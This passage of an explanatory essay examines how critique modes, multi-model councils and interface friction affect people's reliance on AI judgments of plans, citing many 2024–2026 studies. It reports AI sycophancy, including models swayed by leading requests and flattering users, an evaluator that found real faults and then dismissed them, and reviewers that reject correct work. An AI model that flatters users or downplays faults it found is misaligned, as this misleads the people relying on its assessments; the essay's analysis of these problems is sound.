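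odds of a flaw after criticism = odds before × (share of flawed plans criticised ÷ share of sound plans criticised)

If a red-team mode criticizes 90% of flawed plans and 80% of sound ones, its criticism multiplies the odds that a plan is flawed by only 1.125 (90 ÷ 80). A founder who put the chance of a flaw at 20% before the criticism would put it at 22% afterward. The 90% rate means little without the rate for sound plans.

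The table compares this mode with a flatterer and a more selective critic. The rates are invented, and half of the plans are flawed in each case.

| Assistant | Flawed plans criticised | Sound plans criticised | Chance of a flaw if it criticises | Chance of a flaw if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |
| Eager red-team mode | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Selective red-team mode | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |

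A founder learns almost nothing from the praise of an assistant that praises nearly every plan, but its rare criticism deserves attention. An eager red-team mode objects to nearly every plan, so its rare approval is the informative response. Switching from the flattering assistant to the red-team mode makes the feedback harsher without making it much better at separating good plans from bad, and a founder who takes every objection seriously will spend a lot of time repairing sound plans.

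This calculation is based only on whether criticism appears, but the founder can also read the criticism. An objection like "The forecast assumes that nobody cancels" is useful however often the assistant criticises other people's plans, because the founder can check it in a minute. "The positioning may not resonate with investors" is less useful because it could apply to almost any plan.

Specific criticism can still be false. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewing model rejected a correct answer to a geometry problem with a plausible but mistaken argument, and the model that had solved the problem changed its answer from 17 to 7. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models often conclude that correct code fails its requirements, and more elaborate prompts can make this worse. The rate of false criticism seems to vary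 between models. In a test with 15 correct database queries, *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) found that one DeepSeek model flagged 47% as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 33% and o3-mini flagged none. The sample is tiny, so these differences could be due to chance, and the models are old.

False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose a plan contains 200 statements and two are wrong. A reviewer that catches both but also flags 5% of the correct ones will give the founder about 12 objections, ten of them mistaken. Software maintainers already face this problem. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, paid people to report security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the project stopped paying after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports confirmed as flaws below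 5%.

### Letting the critic find nothing

One remedy is to let the assistant answer "no serious fault found". If it is told to list five weaknesses, it can't report that a plan is sound and has to fill the list with trivial or invented ones. The selective mode in the table has this option. It misses 25% of flawed plans, compared with 10% for the eager mode, but when it criticizes a plan, the odds that the plan is flawed triple. A sycophantic model may use the option to approve whatever the founder seems to like, so the request should still leave out "I think it's ready".

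Severity ratings let the assistant mention small faults without implying that the whole plan is flawed. Suppose half of all plans are flawed, and the assistant still criticises 80% of sound plans but calls a fault serious in only 10% of them, compared with 60% of flawed ones. A "serious" rating would then raise the chance of a flaw from 50% to 86%. The labels need definitions, such as "would lead an investor to reject the plan", or the assistant may call everything serious. It can also underrate faults, as Anthropic's engineer found when an evaluator identified real problems and then dismissed them.

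Before releasing a red-team mode, a company can check for both errors by running the mode on sound plans and on plans with serious planted faults. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes automated checks on AI tools for education, recommends pairing an ordinary test set with severe cases that should always fail. The severe cases show whether a change meant to reduce false alarms has also made the checker miss serious failures. The paper found that even a 1% false-alarm rate overwhelmed the people reviewing the flags, because real failures had become so rare.

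The assigned role may matter too. When Kelkar and colleagues gave one of their models 16 factual claims, half of them true, it got all 16 right as a skeptic or judge but left three unresolved as devil's advocate. In the news experiment, people working with a weak AI did better when it showed evidence for and against each option than when it attacked their answer. Both results come from narrow tasks, but they suggest that asking the assistant to judge a plan, with permission to be harsh, may work better than ordering it to argue against the plan.

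Asking for evidence is probably the most useful addition. The founder's red-team instruction might read: "List any faults that would lead an investor to reject this plan. For each one, quote the line, explain the damage and say how I could check it. If there are none, say so." Nobody seems to have tested this wording on business plans, but it would make vague objections harder to write and help the founder catch false ones.

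More criticism can't replace testing the claim. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a system in which AI agents try to refute each reported software flaw before anyone accepts it. In one case, more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the report, unanimously agreed that a security hole existed, but a single practical test showed that it didn't. The founder's equivalent test is to put a cancellation rate into the spreadsheet and see how revenue changes.

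## Showing where several models agree and disagree

The founder can also give the plan to several models and look for where they disagree. In February 2026 Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, released a feature called Model Council that does this. The founder would submit the plan once and get three verdicts and a summary of where they agree and disagree.

### Three answers and a comparison

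In Perplexity's Model Council, the user picks three models and asks one question. Each model answers independently, according to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*, and a "synthesiser" then puts the answers in a table that shows where they agree, where they differ and what only one model raised. Users can also open each full answer. LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026) reports that the models at launch included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0, all since superseded.

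Perplexity promised "a more accurate, higher-confidence answer" in its launch post for Model Council. A display can easily raise users' confidence in an answer without making the answer more accurate. There appears to be no published study of how Model Council affects its users' decisions.

At launch, Perplexity offered Model Council only on the web and only to Max subscribers. In May 2026, Tax Heal's *Perplexity's "Model Council"* (2026) still listed it as available to Max subscribers, with separate access for people who buy credits in Perplexity Computer, another Perplexity product.

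Microsoft has a feature of the same name in Researcher, the research agent in its Copilot assistant. It runs a question through GPT and Claude, keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree and differ and what each contributes. Users need a Copilot licence, an administrator who has allowed Anthropic's models, and a place in Microsoft's early-access programme. TeamAI, which Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) mention in *More Isn't Always Better*, lets users compare several models' answers side by side.

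When someone asks for a judgment, the points that only one model raised may matter most. Suppose two models' responses raise no objection to a founder's forecast, and Claude's response mentions that the forecast leaves out cancellations. The responses don't contradict each other, so the problem may be listed under unique points instead of conflicts, and a founder who only checked the conflicts would miss it.

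The synthesiser also has to make judgments, such as whether "promising but early" and "nearly ready" are the same verdict, and a sycophantic synthesiser could make them in the founder's favour.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a plan is ready, and each is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.75³ = 42.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.25³ = 1.6%. So they all agree in 43.8% of cases, and they are right in 96% of those.

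Now suppose that in half of all cases the three simply share one judge's answer. In that half they always agree, and they are right only 75% of the time. Over all cases, a unanimous verdict is now right about 82% of the time. In general, if *p* is each judge's accuracy and *c* is the share of cases with a shared answer,

chance that a unanimous verdict is right = [c × p + (1 − c) × p³] ÷ [c + (1 − c) × (p³ + (1 − p)³)]

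| Cases in which the judges share one answer | How often they are unanimous | Unanimous verdict right | Two-to-one majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 96% | 75% |
| A quarter | 58% | 87% | 75% |
| Half | 72% | 82% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 75% | – |

The more often a council of models is unanimous, the weaker the evidence its agreement provides. A two-to-one majority is no stronger evidence than a single model's judgment, because the dissenting vote cancels out one of the other two.

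Real models share errors. In the leaderboard analysis that Song cites, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That is much more often than we would expect if their errors were independent, but the figure can't go straight into the formula because it leaves out the questions that one or both models got right. Models learn from much of the same text, and when they search the web they may find the same misleading page.

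The user's wording can also push models toward the same answer. If the founder writes "I've settled on sending this now. Is it ready?", all three models receive the same hint. Announcing a choice like this swayed nearly every model that Parikh tested, so using models from different companies offers little protection.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all plans are flawed, and that each model, when asked neutrally, approves 75% of the sound plans and 25% of the flawed ones. A leading request raises those rates to 90% and 60%, respectively.

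| Result | Chance the plan is sound, neutral request | Chance the plan is sound, leading request |
|---|---|---|
| One model approves | 75% | 60% |
| All three approve | 96% | 77% |

With these numbers, three approvals of a leading request provide about as much evidence as one approval of a neutral one. The founder would gain more from wording the request neutrally than from adding models. A council could also send its models different wordings of the request and report whether the verdict changed.

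### Agreement that meant nothing

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to agreement when it contains no information. With help from an AI, 240 people in Germany and Austria each judged whether the asking prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the right answers beforehand.

All the verdicts came from one model, GPT-5.1, which the researchers queried three times for each listing, once with the photographs, once with the specifications, and once with both. Every query included the asking price. The verdict based on both the photographs and the specifications served as the overall advice. Half of the participants saw only this advice, and the other half also saw the separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. Some people in each half also got short written explanations.

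The researchers picked listings so that the overall advice was right exactly 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement or disagreement among the verdicts was therefore no reason to trust the advice more or less.

| Listings and behaviour | Overall advice only | Separate verdicts shown as well |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
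| Verdicts disagreed: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagreed: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They caught a third fewer of its errors on these listings. Their accuracy still rose by 3.8 points because the AI was right three times out of four. A company that looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the display helped people judge the advice.

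Across all the listings, the gain was 2.2 points and could be due to chance. Average accuracy in the four groups ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, below the 75% that people would have reached by accepting all the advice.

Disagreement between models didn't predict errors in this experiment, so participants who ignored it were right to, and the result doesn't show that people ignore warnings. Participants went wrong by treating agreement as evidence, though it was equally uninformative. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that it remains open whether participants would have used disagreement that did predict errors. Participants also never learned which of their answers were right, so they couldn't find out how informative agreement or disagreement was.

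Mishra and colleagues can't say why agreement was so persuasive. One possibility is that people treated the two verdicts as independent evidence, although the same model had produced both and could have made the same mistake twice. They cite a 2019 study by Yousif, Aboody and Keil, in which people treated matching sources as separate confirmation although the sources relied on one another. People did this even when they were explicitly warned to count only independent sources.

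The same thing could happen with an ordinary assistant. If Claude's reply to the founder began "Market: ready. Finances: ready. Team: ready", it would look like three assessments, even though one model wrote all three lines with the same "I think it's ready" in its context.

### Second opinions

Several experiments have given people advisers that were actually separate. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had 428 people decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answers, which were right for 15 of the reviews. Some also saw a second opinion from another person on every review. These came from three pools of people, which had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% and 30% of the reviews.

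With a second opinion, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, their accuracy did not change significantly. The more often the second opinions disagreed with the AI, the less people relied on it. They also took longer to decide.

A second opinion that keeps contradicting a fairly accurate AI is usually a poor one. This AI got five of the 20 reviews wrong, so someone who agreed with it on only six could have been right on at most 11, those six plus the AI's five errors. Participants saw only that the two advisers disagreed, not how often either was right, and they became warier of the AI in general.

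In a further experiment with 516 people, the results were much the same whether the second opinion was labelled as coming from a person or from another AI. That is some reason to expect users of a model council to behave similarly.

In their last experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues let participants request a second opinion. As a group, people with this option showed a similar trade-off, though they no longer took extra time. Those who requested at least one second opinion accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second adviser agreed with the AI fairly often. Because these people chose to ask, they may already have been better at telling good advice from bad. Lu and colleagues compared them with similar people who never saw a second opinion, but that can't fully rule this out.

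In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to judge whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. A model gave a verdict on each review, eight of them wrong, and highlighted the words that supported it. One group then also saw a second model, which always gave the opposite verdict and highlighted its own evidence.

People who saw both models accepted the first one's wrong answers less often than people who saw only the first. They also accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a single model's evidence for and against, so the benefit didn't come merely from reading both sides. Accuracy was not significantly lower, which Reingold and colleagues take to mean that people hadn't simply rejected more right answers too.

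The arithmetic doesn't support that, because if people accept fewer wrong answers and their accuracy stays the same, they must also be rejecting more right ones. For example, a 15-point drop in overreliance on the eight wrong answers would exactly cancel a 10-point rise in underreliance on the 12 right ones. Accuracy may have risen by too little for the experiment to detect, but self-reported trust was lowest in the group that saw the dissenting model, which fits the explanation that people also rejected more right answers.

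### Panels of three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba varied whether people got advice from one, three or five AIs. Each of the 260 participants made 50 predictions about one of three subjects: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They answered before seeing the advice and again afterward. The AIs were simple statistical models called decision trees, not chatbots, although GPT-4o worded the explanations. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases.

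People did better with three advisers than with one on income (73.7% right compared with 70.6%) and on dating (medians of 68% and 64%), but there was no clear difference on reoffending. Five advisers did not help significantly more than one on any subject.

The panels of three were sometimes unanimous and sometimes split two to one. This table shows what people did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

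| Subject | Switched to a right majority: unanimous | Switched to a right majority: one dissent | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: one dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When one adviser dissented, people were far more likely to keep a right answer if the majority was wrong, but also far less likely to correct a wrong answer if the majority was right. They seem to have stuck with their first answer more often, whether or not it was right.

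Unlike Mishra and colleagues, Tsuchiya and Baba didn't hold accuracy constant. Their advisers tended to be more accurate when they all agreed, so following a unanimous panel was often sensible. This also means the table compares different cases, so some of the contrast may come from how hard they were.

With five advisers, people's answers improved after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion, which some participants reported. But a three-to-two split also provides very little information. If the advisers' errors were independent, the majority would be right 70% of the time, as often as a single adviser.

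Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views, because even one dissenting adviser can reduce the pressure to conform. The results from the panels of five only partly support this. On two of the three subjects, a single dissent made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer. But it didn't make them significantly more likely to keep a right answer against a wrong majority, and on reoffending they did so slightly less often (50%, compared with 58% for a unanimous panel).

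In a second study, with 88 more people, the advisers had faces, names and a conversational tone. These features made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance, so advisers presented as named characters may be no more persuasive than a plain table.

### Contradictions inside an answer

An answer can also contradict itself. The assistant might call the founder's forecast conservative in one paragraph and mention in the next that it assumes every customer stays forever. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people think aloud as they read a language model's answers, and found that inconsistencies in the explanations affected how much people relied on the answers. In a later experiment, such inconsistencies reduced the overreliance that explanations otherwise encouraged. Mishra and colleagues, summarising this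 work, add that reliance fell only for wrong answers.

That sets it apart from the second opinions and the panels, probably because the conflict is within a single answer. When two models disagree, the founder knows that one is wrong but not which, whereas when an answer contradicts itself, the founder can see what is wrong with it. This works only if people notice the contradiction, and few will if a fluent writer puts the two incompatible claims far enough apart.

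Asking one model the same question several times can reveal such problems. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a single GPT-4 answer and two sets of ten answers to the same question. Colours marked similar passages in one of the sets. Questionnaires on trust, workload and how human the model seemed showed no statistically significant differences, which is unsurprising with so few people.

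In interviews, several participants used the ten answers to check one another. One thought the model was "pretty reliable" because the answers overlapped so much, while another said that disagreement among the ten would lower their trust. But ten answers from one model can all contain the same mistake. Their overlap shows how consistently the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is true. Variation can also mislead, as when one participant took the different facts in different answers as a sign that the model knew a lot.

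One question was which of three women has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest and has a sister. The answer is Clarissa. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight began by naming Keira, so a majority vote would have been wrong. Yet five of those eight went on to state that Keira's brother must be younger than her, so someone who read two or three of the answers closely could have solved the puzzle. Current models would find this puzzle easy, but the same could happen with a harder question.

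### Which displays help people reject only the wrong answers

| Display | Effect on accepting wrong answers | Effect on accepting right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion on every case (Lu and colleagues) | Fell | Fell |
| A second model that always disagrees (Reingold and colleagues) | Fell | Probably fell |
| One dissent in a panel of three (Tsuchiya and Baba) | Lower than with a unanimous panel | Lower than with a unanimous panel |
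| Agreement between parts of one system (Mishra and colleagues) | Rose | Rose |
| Disagreement between parts of one system (Mishra and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Contradictions within an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Fell | No comparable fall |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | Fell | Rose |

Most of these displays raised or lowered people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Only contradictions and source links seem to have helped people tell the two apart. Both give readers something to check in the answer itself, which a tally such as "two of three models approve" does not.

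If a council of models reports only verdicts, the founder will probably trust the plan more after a unanimous yes and less after a split, without getting any better at finding its flaw. A line such as "Claude flagged a missing cancellation rate in row 14; GPT assumed three-year contracts" would be more useful, because the founder can open the spreadsheet and check.

All of these experiments used questions with right answers. When models disagree about whether a pitch is persuasive, the disagreement may reflect different tastes, and checking won't show which model is correct. The disagreement could still be worth seeing, since investors' tastes differ too.

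### Showing conflicts and explaining them

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they disagree. That would remove the display of agreement, which made people miss errors. But in their experiment, seeing disagreement didn't change what people did, so the remaining display would have had no effect. Regular users would also learn that a reply without separate verdicts means the models agreed, which may reassure them just as much as seeing the agreement.

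They also propose telling users how reliable the answers are when models disagree. For instance, the interface might show that when these models split two to one on similar questions, the majority has been right 75% of the time. This addresses the central problem in all these experiments, which is that people had to guess how agreement and disagreement related to reliability. To calculate the figure, the company would need a record of past questions with known answers. It could build one for questions like "Does this forecast include cancellations?" but would struggle to do so for "Is this plan ready?" Without such a record, a warning would be a guess and could push people away from good advice, as the second opinions did.

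Their other proposal is to explain the conflict. In the car experiment, each separate explanation used only its own material, and the prompt for the overall explanation banned any language that would reveal a conflict. People could see that the photographs and the specifications conflicted, but they weren't told why. One explanation might have been that the car looked well kept in the photographs but had a very high mileage for its price. This seems the most promising of the three ideas, because it gives people a reason they can check rather than just a vote. However, the model that writes the explanation may generate a neat but false reason for a difference that was due to chance.

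Tsuchiya and Baba suggest arranging the advisers' reasons so that people can compare them easily, or having the AIs debate and then presenting a consensus or a summary of pros and cons. They warn that filtering out too much disagreement could leave people with less to examine. If the debate removed the third model's objection about cancellations, the founder would get a simpler answer but lose the one useful comment.

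Showing another opinion only when people ask for it avoids burdening them with one every time. Results from Lu and colleagues give this design some support, but it relies on people suspecting that something is wrong. A founder who is pleased to be told "it's ready" has little reason to ask for another opinion.

### Money, time and reading

Model Council generates three answers and a comparison, while an ordinary request needs one answer. If each step cost ten cents, a question would cost 40 cents instead of ten. The extra 30 cents is small compared with what sending investors a flawed plan could cost, but it adds up if someone uses the council for every question. LeBigData notes that the council is also slower than a single model, which makes it a poor fit for quick questions.

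The extra reading is probably a bigger burden than the extra computing. At 240 words a minute, three 800-word answers take about ten minutes to read, while one takes a little over three. The summary table can cut that to a minute, but the founder then relies on the synthesiser to include what matters and may never see the reasoning behind each verdict.

The benefit of three advisers may also depend on people reading what each one says. Tsuchiya and Baba showed the advice one AI at a time and made participants identify the features each AI had relied on before they could continue. Someone who instead glances at a table and sees three ticks may feel reassured without becoming more accurate.

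Narrow questions make the answers faster to read and disagreements easier to resolve. If the founder asks three models only whether the forecast allows for cancellations, and has them quote the row that shows it, the three short answers take less than a minute to read and the founder can settle any disagreement by checking the spreadsheet.

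## Adding friction only to some requests

Selective friction adds an extra step only to requests where it seems likely to help. A founder might accept ten minutes of extra reading for a verdict on a business plan, but not for a currency conversion. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the idea in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, using a language model that is now several generations old.

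### An extra click on some topics

Collins and colleagues asked 100 people in the US multiple-choice questions on four subjects. Participants could press a button to see the AI's answer. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy on foreign policy and computer science so that its reliability varied by subject.

All participants first took a quiz with five questions per subject. In the friction group, people who scored higher than the AI's average on a subject saw a second button whenever they asked for the AI's answer on that subject. They were asked in a message if they really wanted to see the answer and were shown how the two scores compared, such as 3 out of 10 for the AI and 4 out of 10 for the participant.

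| Subject | AI's accuracy | People who met the extra step (of 53) | Accuracy, ordinary group | Accuracy, friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| Elementary maths | About 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | About 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% |

(The paper's printed formula reverses the rule for adding friction, but these counts fit the rule described in its text.)

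The friction group looked at the AI's answers significantly less often on all four subjects, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. Collins and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in overreliance, but they counted how often people looked, not how often they accepted a wrong answer. On foreign policy and maths, the AI was wrong about 70% of the time, so looking less often should have helped anyone who had been following its answers. Perhaps few people did follow them, because after each question they learned whether they and the AI had been right.

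Surprisingly, people in the friction group also consulted the AI less on biology questions, which had no extra step and were the one subject where it was usually right. Warnings about its maths may have lowered their opinion of it in general. They guessed that it would get 55% of biology questions right, compared with 60% in the ordinary group, though that difference is within the margin of error. Consulting the AI less did not measurably lower their scores. But a founder who learns to distrust an assistant's forecasts might also ignore its sound advice on contracts.

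The message also gave people information, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the extra click. One participant credited the scores in the message, but those scores were unreliable. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 37% chance of getting at least two of five questions right, which was enough to beat an AI that averaged 30%. The message would then have told the guesser that they knew more than the AI.

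### Friction that ends when people engage

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) made friction depend on what people had already done. At Google DeepMind, they had 398 people write a short argument about the four-day working week, using four source summaries. Then, without AI help, participants judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half of the passages contained an error.

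One group wrote without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third had a chatbot that guided them at first and offered to write text only after their draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument. A second model checked the draft for these and filled in a progress indicator. The fourth group had the same guiding chatbot, but its writing mode unlocked on a schedule copied from someone in the third group.

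| Result | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by engagement | Unlocked by timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Errors both found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% | 45% |

People with the engagement lock spent almost five minutes longer writing and that much less time judging, so they took as long overall as people with the ordinary chatbot. They also reported more effort. Su and colleagues suggest that early work on the argument made the later judging easier. They report that this group had the highest accuracy per minute, but the advantage came from speed, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

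The timer is a useful comparison because it separates engagement from waiting. Of the 60 people whose writing mode unlocked on schedule, 38 hadn't yet written a position and a supporting argument, and 16 of those had written nothing. Even so, they found and classified errors about as well as people with the engagement lock, but more slowly. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the timer group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a software fault kept the writing mode locked for 14 of its 94 members.

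### Recognising a request for a judgment

A system that adds friction only to evaluative requests has to recognise them. Searching for phrases such as "is this good?" would miss "I'm sending this to investors tonight", which implies a request for a verdict. It might also catch "Is this a good place for a comma?" A model that reads the whole conversation should make fewer of these mistakes.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a classifier of this kind. It looked for conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, often starting with "Should I...?", and left out requests for facts or general opinions. It found them in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations. Anthropic warns that its automated graders may misclassify some conversations.

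That is probably the closest published figure for evaluative requests, although it covers personal decisions and not every draft or plan. In a 2026 usage update, OpenAI lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as ChatGPT's leading uses. Each could include requests for a judgment as well as other requests.

Because evaluative requests are a minority, even a good detector makes many mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are evaluative and the detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It triggers on 90 of the 100 evaluative messages and on 90 of the 900 others. That makes 180 triggers, half of them mistaken. In general,

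share of triggers that are mistaken = (1 − b) × f ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

where *b* is the share of messages that are evaluative, *d* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other messages that set it off.

| Evaluative messages | Right on evaluative messages | Right on other messages | Triggers per 1,000 | Mistaken triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 180 | 50% |
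| 6% | 90% | 90% | 148 | 64% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 108 | 92% |
| 10% | 99% | 90% | 189 | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 99 | 9% |

The last two rows show that a developer should focus on not adding friction to ordinary messages. This nearly eliminates mistakes, while catching nearly every evaluative message barely changes the share of mistakes.

Aiming friction only at the riskiest requests makes the problem worse. Using its own automatic measure, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations but 25% of those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12% of guidance conversations and roughly 0.7% of all conversations, so a detector aimed at them would do even worse than the one in the 1% row. User pushback might be easier to detect. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

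Selective friction that is unnecessary half the time is still much better than adding friction to every message, which in this example would be unnecessary 90% of the time. With a 30-second wait, selective friction would add 90 minutes of waiting per 1,000 messages, compared with more than eight hours if every message triggered it. If the intervention happens out of the user's sight, such as sending the plan to a fresh evaluator, a mistaken trigger uses some computing and may slow the answer, but requires no effort from the user.

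### Clarifying questions made people check less

Assistants increasingly ask a question or two before they answer, which is a mild form of friction. *Is That Clear?* (November 2026) tested how such questions affect people's use of the answer. In the experiment, 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Every participant got one sound answer from the assistant and two that broke a stated requirement.

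In one scenario, a lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A flawed answer matched the user's choice but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

After the assistant asked clarifying questions, people reviewed its answer for an average of 55 seconds before evaluating it, compared with 81 seconds without questions. They accepted 76% of the sound answers unchanged, up from 61%, but also 52% of the flawed ones, up from 39%. They felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check, although their trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly.

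The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, so the experiment can't show whether clarifying questions make an AI more accurate. The questions did make its answers fit people's tastes better. Participants asked for a change because of preference in 11% of cases, compared with 19% without questions. They may therefore have been right to accept more of the sound answers. But the better fit didn't justify accepting the flawed answers, which broke requirements that were on the screen the whole time.

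The questions also affected where people looked for errors. People accepted 60% of flawed answers when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. This may be because the topic they had been asked about felt settled, or because that part of the answer visibly followed their choice. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

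A founder might have the same experience if the assistant asked which kind of investor the plan was for, then called it "ready for early-stage investors". The verdict would feel tailored, even though the question had nothing to do with cancellations. Friction that collects information for the AI can therefore have the opposite effect from friction that makes a person think. *Is That Clear?* suggests asking people to compare the answer with their requirements after they receive it, but didn't test this.

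### Always on, on by default or on request

If a system adds friction to every request, it doesn't have to detect which ones need it. But this makes every exchange more work, and some people who tried Chen and Gero's chatbots looked for ways around the friction. If users have to request friction, only those who want it do the extra work, but those who need it may not ask for it.

Real conversations give some idea of how often people check an answer unprompted. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a model to label users' replies to checkable claims and recommendations in two large collections of chatbot conversations. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of about 369,000 replies, and continued without visible objection in the rest.

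This scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five such replies, the top tenth had scrutiny in more than 70% of those replies. These heavily scrutinised conversations made up 14% of those that began with technical help but only 5.2% of those that began with writing, which probably include many requests to judge a draft. Users might therefore use a red-team button least in writing conversations, where flattery about drafts is most likely.

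That inference has limits. Users who checked an answer elsewhere count as accepting it, and the data don't show which answers were wrong. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection. Biswas and Lin also had only one person check the model's labels.

*Is That Clear?* has more direct evidence, because its researchers knew where the errors were. At the end, they explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. In 84 cases, participants said they had suspected a problem without identifying it, but in 90% of them they had left the flawed paragraph unchanged. Some of these suspicions may be hindsight, but vague doubts seldom led participants to ask for a correction, even though 143 of the 180 had said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI.

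Friction that is on by default doesn't depend on anyone asking for it, even if people can turn it off. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, 98 of 107 people earned access to a mode in which the chatbot would write for them. The interface told them so but left them in the guiding mode until they chose to switch. Only 46 of the 98 ever sent a request in the writing mode, so more than half stayed with the default even though they were free to leave it. They may have found the guiding mode good enough or had little left to write, so this doesn't prove that they preferred friction.

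When a founder asks an AI to judge a plan, the interface might by default show one question, "What cancellation rate does your forecast assume?", beside a button marked "Just answer". If the question appeared when it wasn't needed, the founder would be able to skip it with one click.

### Clicking past a repeated prompt

The founder may also learn to press "Just answer" without reading the question. There is little direct evidence on this kind of habituation with AI assistants. The experiments on extra clicks, locked chatbots and clarifying questions each took about an hour or less, which is too short to show how people respond after a hundred prompts.

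The nearest evidence comes from a study by Kocaballi and colleagues, in which six designers worked with AI ideas that were deliberately hard to read. One designer's tolerance fell sharply in the final round, which the researchers call "friction fatigue". But this was only one person, and the rounds came in a fixed order, so the cause could as easily have been the interface used in that round. The researchers suggest easing the friction as a session goes on, but that might remove it when people are tired and least likely to check for themselves.

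False triggers should make habituation worse, because if half of the prompts are unnecessary, it is reasonable to get into the habit of ignoring them. A company could check for this by measuring whether people dismiss prompts faster over several weeks. It could also plant occasional errors in a test group's answers to see whether the prompts still help people catch them.

### Who pays the cost and who decides

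Friction may burden experts more than it helps them. An accountant who asks an assistant to check a routine forecast learns nothing from being asked about cancellation rates. Collins and colleagues added friction for people who knew more than the AI, which makes sense if the aim is to stop them from following advice worse than their own judgment. If the aim is to catch errors that people would miss, a designer might add it for novices instead. In either case, Collins and colleagues warn that friction could fall unevenly on groups whose expertise differs. It may also fall mostly on people with a low need for cognition, who gained less from forcing functions in some earlier experiments.

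People in a hurry may also lose more than they gain, since users of the engagement lock made up the extra minutes only on a second task.

People in distress are harder to design for. Anthropic found users asking about medication doses and infant care, and some told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Making such a person wait, or asking for their own answer first, could delay the only help they have. But people in distress may also be asking about a relationship, a topic on which Claude was more often sycophantic. In such cases it seems safer to have the AI do the extra work by running a second evaluation that the user doesn't have to wait for or answer.

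The general objection to friction is that it is paternalistic. Adults can decide for themselves how much thought a decision deserves, and a company that slows them down substitutes its judgment for theirs, usually without knowing what is at stake. Collins and colleagues answer with an argument from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", that leaving an interface unchanged is also a choice. An instant verdict with no prompt to check it steers people toward accepting it, and the companies that choose this default have commercial reasons to prefer it.

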